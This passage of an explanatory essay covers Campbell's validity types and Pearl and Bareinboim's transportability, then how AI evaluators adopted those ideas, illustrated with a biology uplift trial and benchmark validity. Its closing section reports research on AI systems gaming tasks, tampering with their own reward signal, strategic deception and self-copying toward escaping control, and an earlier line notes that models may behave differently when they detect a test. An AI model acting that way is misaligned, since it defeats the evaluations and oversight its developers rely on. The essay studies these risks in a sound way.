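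| Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002 | Is the link causal, for the treatment and outcome as studied? | What should the people, settings, treatments and outcomes be called? | Does the effect hold over variation in any of the four? |

Campbell had tried to fix the confusion in 1986 by renaming both kinds of validity. Internal validity became "local molar causal validity". "Local" meant that the claim covers only the people, treatments, outcomes and settings in the study, and "molar" meant that it concerns the whole treatment package, not the separate parts. External validity became "proximal similarity", because he thought researchers should generalize by comparing the observable features of what they studied with those of the category they have in mind. Cook and Shadish report that neither name caught on. In 2002 Shadish, Cook and Campbell said they were "modestly dismayed" by the many uses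 of the old labels, including some of their own, and urged researchers to explain what they mean by a label whenever they use it.

### Later criticism

Debate over the validity types continued after the 2002 revision. Chen, Donaldson and Mark (2011) collected proposals to reclassify or expand them in *Advancing Validity in Outcome Evaluation* and gave Shadish the last chapter for a rebuttal. Charles Reichardt, a psychologist, published four criticisms of the 2002 scheme and proposed an alternative.

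Reichardt argued in 2008 that internal validity does not apply to the causal claims that researchers usually make. For example, they write that therapy reduces conflict, not that whatever happened in one clinic changed whatever one scale measured. Reichardt also argued that construct and external validity are the same thing. If an experiment uses second-year university students, then on Reichardt's account, saying that they represent young adults means that the same effect would hold for young adults, which is a claim about external validity.

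Lund (2024), in *The Campbellian Construct Validity*, rejects this second argument. Finding an effect in two very different groups shows that it generalizes, but not that researchers have named either group correctly. Naming a sample of students correctly also doesn't guarantee that the effect extends to pensioners. Lund seems right that generalizing an effect and naming a group correctly are not equivalent, though results sometimes show that a name was too broad, as in Feldman's study of cooperation.

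Lund accepts the objection to internal validity, however, and illustrates it in *A Revision of the Campbellian Validity System* (2020) with an invented trial of therapy for young offenders. The trial measures their conflicts with other people on a 100-point scale, and all three groups receive the ordinary programme. Scores fall by 5 points in the group that receives nothing else, by 15 in the group that also gets general attention from staff, and by 35 in the group that also gets therapy. The whole therapy package therefore lowers conflict by 30 points (35 minus 5), and the specific therapy component lowers it by 20 (35 minus 15). Both figures are correct, so a claim about the effect of "therapy" is unclear until the researcher says which cause it refers to.

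Lund therefore replaces internal validity with "causal validity", which requires a real causal link, sound statistics and correct names. "Generalization validity" depends on causal validity. A fifth type, "theoretical validity", covers experiments that test a theory and were never meant to generalize. For example, Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys a choice between a wire "mother" that supplied food and a cloth one. They mostly preferred the cloth one, which counted against the theory that attachment comes from feeding, even though wild monkeys never face such a choice.

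Lund's scheme is closer to how researchers state their conclusions. But under this scheme, a claim can lack causal validity either because the treatment had no effect or because the researcher mislabeled it. Shadish, Cook and Campbell had kept internal and construct validity separate because researchers need different evidence to find each mistake.

### Five principles of generalization

Random sampling would justify generalizing from a study, but it is rarely feasible in experiments. Many institutions refuse to take part, and nobody has a complete list of possible treatments to draw from. Scientists generalize anyway, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell identified five principles in how they do it. The examples here apply the principles to the nurses' course.

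1. **Surface similarity:** Researchers compare the visible features of the study with those of the target. A Toronto hospital that performs the same operations looks like a good match.
2. **Ruling out irrelevancies:** They identify differences that do not change the effect, such as the colour of the nurses' uniforms.
3. **Making discriminations:** They identify differences that do limit it. The course may not help patients who don't speak the nurses' language.
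4. **Interpolation and extrapolation:** They estimate values between or beyond those studied. Results for one-hour and three-hour courses are a better guide to a two-hour course than to a ten-hour one.
5. **Causal explanation:** They find out why the treatment works. If the course helps by giving patients a sense of control, other ways of doing that may help too.

Surface similarity is the easiest of the five principles to apply, but it can mislead. Cook and Shadish point out that dolphins and sharks both have fins, swim and live only in water, yet biologists put them in different classes. A causal explanation is a better guide when researchers have one. But a researcher who follows all five principles may still not know how large the effect will be in a new place.

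### Transportability

In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) treat that problem mathematically. They complain that writers on external validity mostly list threats and rarely state the assumptions under which a result would carry over. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population by combining the results of an experiment done elsewhere with non-experimental data about that population.

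In the simplest case, researchers take the effect in each subgroup of the study and average these effects using the subgroup's share of the target population:

effect in target = sum of (effect in subgroup × subgroup's share of target)

Suppose a checklist raises novice nurses' scores on a safety test by 10 points and expert nurses' scores by 2. In the study, 80% of the nurses were novices and 20% were experts, but at a hospital that wants to use the checklist, 30% are novices and 70% are experts.

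Study: 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 8.4 points

Target: 0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 2 = 4.4 points

The hospital should expect about half the benefit the study found. This prediction is right only if the study estimated both subgroup effects correctly and the hospital knows its own mix of staff. The most demanding assumption is that the checklist helps a novice in the hospital as much as a novice in the study, and likewise for experts. That assumption could fail if the hospital is so short-staffed that nobody has time to use the checklist.

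Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim contributed a way to work out when it is justified, and they show that it can go wrong even in simple cases. Suppose nobody recorded the nurses' experience, only whether they held a certificate. In the study, the certificate holders were exactly the experts. The target hospital has the same 80/20 mix of novices and experts as the study, but it hands out certificates early, so 70% of its nurses hold one. Reweighting by certificates gives 4.4 points, but the correct answer is still 8.4. Nobody could detect the mistake from data on certificates, checklists and scores, because the same figures would also fit a hospital that really had 70% experts.

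The formula can also fail if the treatment changes the variable that defines the subgroups. For example, researchers could not simply reweight by the nurses' confidence after using the checklist, because the checklist may affect their confidence.

To tell these cases apart, Pearl and Bareinboim draw selection diagrams. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square points to each variable that may come about differently in the two populations. In the original checklist example, a square points to experience, because the hospitals have different mixes of staff. No square points to the test score, on the assumption that equally experienced nurses respond alike. Researchers can then use algebraic rules to work out whether their data are enough to calculate the effect in the target population, and by what formula. If squares point to every variable, the populations may have nothing in common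 and the experiment is no help. Researchers still have to use what they know about the two populations to decide where the squares go.

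## How AI researchers came to use these validity types

By the mid-2020s, researchers were running randomized trials to measure how AI systems affect people's performance. In an AI evaluation trial, which many call a human uplift study, researchers randomly choose which participants may use an AI system, then compare how well those with and without access do a task. These trials raise problems that Campbell and his colleagues had already named, such as a control group gaining access to the treatment. Other AI researchers took validity terms from test theory to judge benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that a model answers without human participants. The two groups of researchers sometimes use the same words for different things.

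### Why AI researchers borrowed the terms

The adopters' main complaint is that AI evaluation lacks standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) reports virtually no established standards of best practice in the field. Even "uplift" has several meanings. The research organization RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK AI Safety Institute for help to people who want to cause harm, and OpenAI for differences between versions of a model. The word also implies that AI helps. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that some trials find no improvement, citing a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

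Benchmark reporting is also poor. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a score.

Governments and companies rely on such results anyway. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and developers have promised safeguards that depend on evaluation results. In July 2025 the European Commission released its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Georgetown University's research centre CSET describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. In a safety framework matched to the code, METR (2025) lists "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility"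 as scientific standards for model evaluations. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had already proposed these three standards, along with portability, for evaluations under the Act.

Machine learning researchers, including Jacobs and Wallach in 2019, had discussed validity earlier. In 2025, Wallach and colleagues argued in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that the field should learn from how social scientists measure things.

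### What practitioners reported

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running AI evaluation trials. They discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomized. The median study had 110 participants, and three will probably never be made public because of security or commercial concerns.

Paskov and colleagues drew nine problems from the interviews and sorted them under construct, internal and external validity. The only one they rated as specific to language models was that the treatment can change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests.

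If an update reaches the whole treated group at once, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but the researchers have measured the effect of a changing product. Paskov and colleagues see a threat to internal validity when some participants get the new version while others still have the old one. In Campbell's terms, access to AI could still have caused the difference between the treated and control groups, but the researchers would have trouble saying which version caused it, which is a problem of construct validity.

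The other eight problems have precedents, though half of them are harder to fix than usual. Anyone in a control group can open a chatbot, whereas control patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug. Researchers also struggle to decide which tools a control group without AI should have, because ordinary software increasingly includes AI. Those who study misuse cannot recruit real attackers, and one researcher who studied legal work used law students because lawyers cost too much. Short, supervised sessions keep the groups separate but don't closely resemble ordinary work, while longer, more realistic studies give participants more chances to share what they have learned.

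Paskov and colleagues left out statistical conclusion validity because the interviewees' problems concerned defining, identifying and generalizing effects, and not the statistics.

### The May 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* keeps all four validity types from the 2002 book and adds a fifth principle, "transparency, repeatability, and verification", which has four levels. Researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and code, then have an independent party check that the shared material is complete and works. At the fourth level, other people rerun the analysis, try different reasonable analyses, or repeat the study with new participants.

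Outsiders can't judge the four types of validity without knowing what the researchers did, so they need transparency. But transparency is not itself a type of validity in the 2002 sense, since a secret study can reach a true conclusion. The guidelines also drop Campbell and Stanley's ranking of internal validity above external validity. They treat all the principles as equally important, because a study with a sound causal estimate still answers the wrong question if its outcome was badly chosen.

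The 33 guidelines put the principles into practice. Researchers should keep the model version fixed, log who actually uses AI, and measure participants' experience with AI before randomizing. They should name one main outcome in advance. The control group should get the same software with the AI features switched off, so that the effects of a better interface aren't mistaken for effects of the AI. The main analysis should keep participants in their assigned groups, even if they ignored the assignment.

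The most demanding step in the guidelines is to tighten the significance threshold from the usual .05 to .005 for novel claims that AI caused something, because false positives could mislead a young field. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and very large preregistered trials.

This requires much larger trials. The reading-course trial described earlier needed 64 pupils per group for 80% power, and at .005 it would need about 109. The guidelines advise planning for smaller effects, of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.4, a trial with 110 participants (the median in the interviews) split evenly between two groups would have less than a one in four chance of passing the threshold.

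*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial run of a study protocol with volunteers and concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It favors a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, and argues that regulators do not currently need a yes-or-no answer. But companies that tie safeguards to risk thresholds do need to decide whether a model has crossed one. Researchers can also combine hypothesis testing with detailed description, and the guidelines call for interviews and chat logs alongside quantitative results.

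### Old threats in new places

The guidelines also adapt the 2002 list of threats to AI. "Contamination" means that the control group uses AI anyway, and "model version drift" means that the model changes during the study. Researchers agree on most of the problems but not on where they belong:

| Problem | Paskov and colleagues | May 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The control group uses AI | Internal | Internal |
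| The model changes during the study | Construct and internal | Internal |
| Participants' expectations affect their work | Internal and external | Construct and internal |
| The participants are not the people of interest | External | External |
| The report omits key details | External | Transparency |

The guidelines cite the 2002 book but do not always follow it. They list contamination, resentment and rivalry in the control group under internal validity, as Cook and Campbell did in 1979, whereas the 2002 book lists them under construct validity. They also list novelty as a threat to internal validity, though Bracht and Glass had treated it as a threat to external validity.

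"Instrumentation" has changed meaning. In 1963 it meant a change in the measuring instrument or the scorers, but the guidelines' example is an update to the AI tool's interface, which is part of the treatment. *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026), a software engineering study, describes the change in its automated stakeholder from GPT-3 in one experiment to GPT-4 in the next as an instrumentation threat. The researchers sensibly reported the two experiments separately. But other researchers who use this label could choose the wrong remedy, because blind scoring protects against biased scorers but not against a changed model.

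### One trial, four questions

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work. Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could help such people produce a virus, and the trial's tasks stood in for steps in that process. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet.

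The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is:

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial therefore did not show that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Statistical conclusion validity, which Paskov and colleagues left out, was the trial's weakest point. Hong is an author of both papers.

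Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = .059). The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. But they added this analysis after the fact, because so few people had finished. The step-by-step record is the kind of description that critics of hypothesis testing want, and here it is more informative than the main result.

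Internal validity was much stronger. An independent statistician carried out the random assignment, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The participants unavoidably knew whether they had AI. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four of its 76 members still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusions.

Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, 13 in the AI group and 12 in the internet group. The main analysis counted them as failures. When the researchers looked only at people who had attended nearly every session, the cell culture result became significant at the usual threshold (79.7% against 62.5%, p = .025), though not at .005. Campbell and Stanley had warned against dropping people who miss sessions. It is reassuring that the two groups lost similar numbers of people, but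 AI could still have kept a different kind of person in the study.

Results for single tasks are also harder to interpret because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce a virus. A difference in virus production might only reflect a difference in cell culture.

Construct validity depends on what the researchers call the treatment and the outcome. The treatment was access to AI, which some people barely used. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The whole group also received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the comparison stayed fair, but the treatment was "the leading models of summer 2025" rather than any particular model. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified, so "ability to produce a virus" would be too broad a name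 for the outcome they measured.

The trial's participants and timing limit its external validity. Most participants were undergraduates, and all came from the Boston area. They had to be free for eight weeks and willing to be assigned to either group. Like the one school system in ten that agreed to Campbell and Stanley's imagined experiment, they may differ from everyone else in ways that change the effect. For example, people who already depend on AI might not volunteer for a study that could make them work without it. Real attackers would also have different motives and more freedom.

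Models have advanced greatly since the trial. In Cronbach's terms, a model released in 2026 belongs to *UTOS, because the researchers never observed it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The May 2026 guidelines include a template for stating a result without overstating it. For this trial, the statement would be roughly: among 153 novices in one Massachusetts laboratory, over eight weeks, assignment to mid-2025 AI models multiplied the completion rate for three core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access alone.

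### Benchmarks and causal claims

Internal validity concerns causal claims, so it matters when someone explains a difference in scores, but not when they only report that a model answered 75% of a set of mathematics problems correctly. Suppose a company changes its training method and its next model scores ten points higher. The new method may be the reason, but the company may also have used more data, or some of the test questions may have leaked into the training data. The extra data and the leaked questions are rival explanations of the kind Campbell and Stanley listed.

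This helps explain why internal validity is missing from the best-known validity framework for benchmarks. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, take five types from test theory:

- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its scores agree with an accepted standard, or predict a later outcome?
- Construct validity: does it measure the ability it claims to measure?
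- External validity: do the results hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the results?

The last type follows Messick, whose broad use of "validity" Shadish, Cook and Campbell had rejected.

Which types of validity matter most depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra needs criterion validity, and anyone can check it by giving the model those problems. The claim that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert needs construct validity and is much harder to support, because nobody can measure reasoning directly. A benchmark may support the narrower claim even if it fails to support the broader one.

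Salaudeen and colleagues also use external validity to mean that a model's *performance* would hold elsewhere, whereas Campbell meant that the *effect* of a treatment would. The difference matters because a benchmark has no control group whose score the researcher could subtract, so if a convenient question format adds ten points, the model looks ten points better than it will be in use.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test, which resembles the 1963 threat of reactive arrangements.

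In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied three of Salaudeen and colleagues' validity types to research on loss of control, where realistic tests are scarce. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three authors independently rated each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

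They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so it does not mean that the risk is small. The studies also covered only models released up to mid-2025. Some ratings depended heavily on how strict the raters were. For example, the evidence on situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself, was rated "weakly implausible", but more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible" and stricter scoring "highly implausible".

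The review's three types leave out a separate rating for internal validity, even though some of the reviewed studies make causal claims. For example, Uuk and colleagues report evidence that models which learn to game simple tasks can go on to tamper with their own reward signal, and that standard countermeasures do not stop this. Internal validity here concerns whether the early gaming led to the tampering and whether the countermeasures had any effect.

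None of the 19 studies achieved high external validity. Uuk and colleagues think that responsible research practices may make this impossible for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether an AI system would escape human control would have to give it a real chance to escape.
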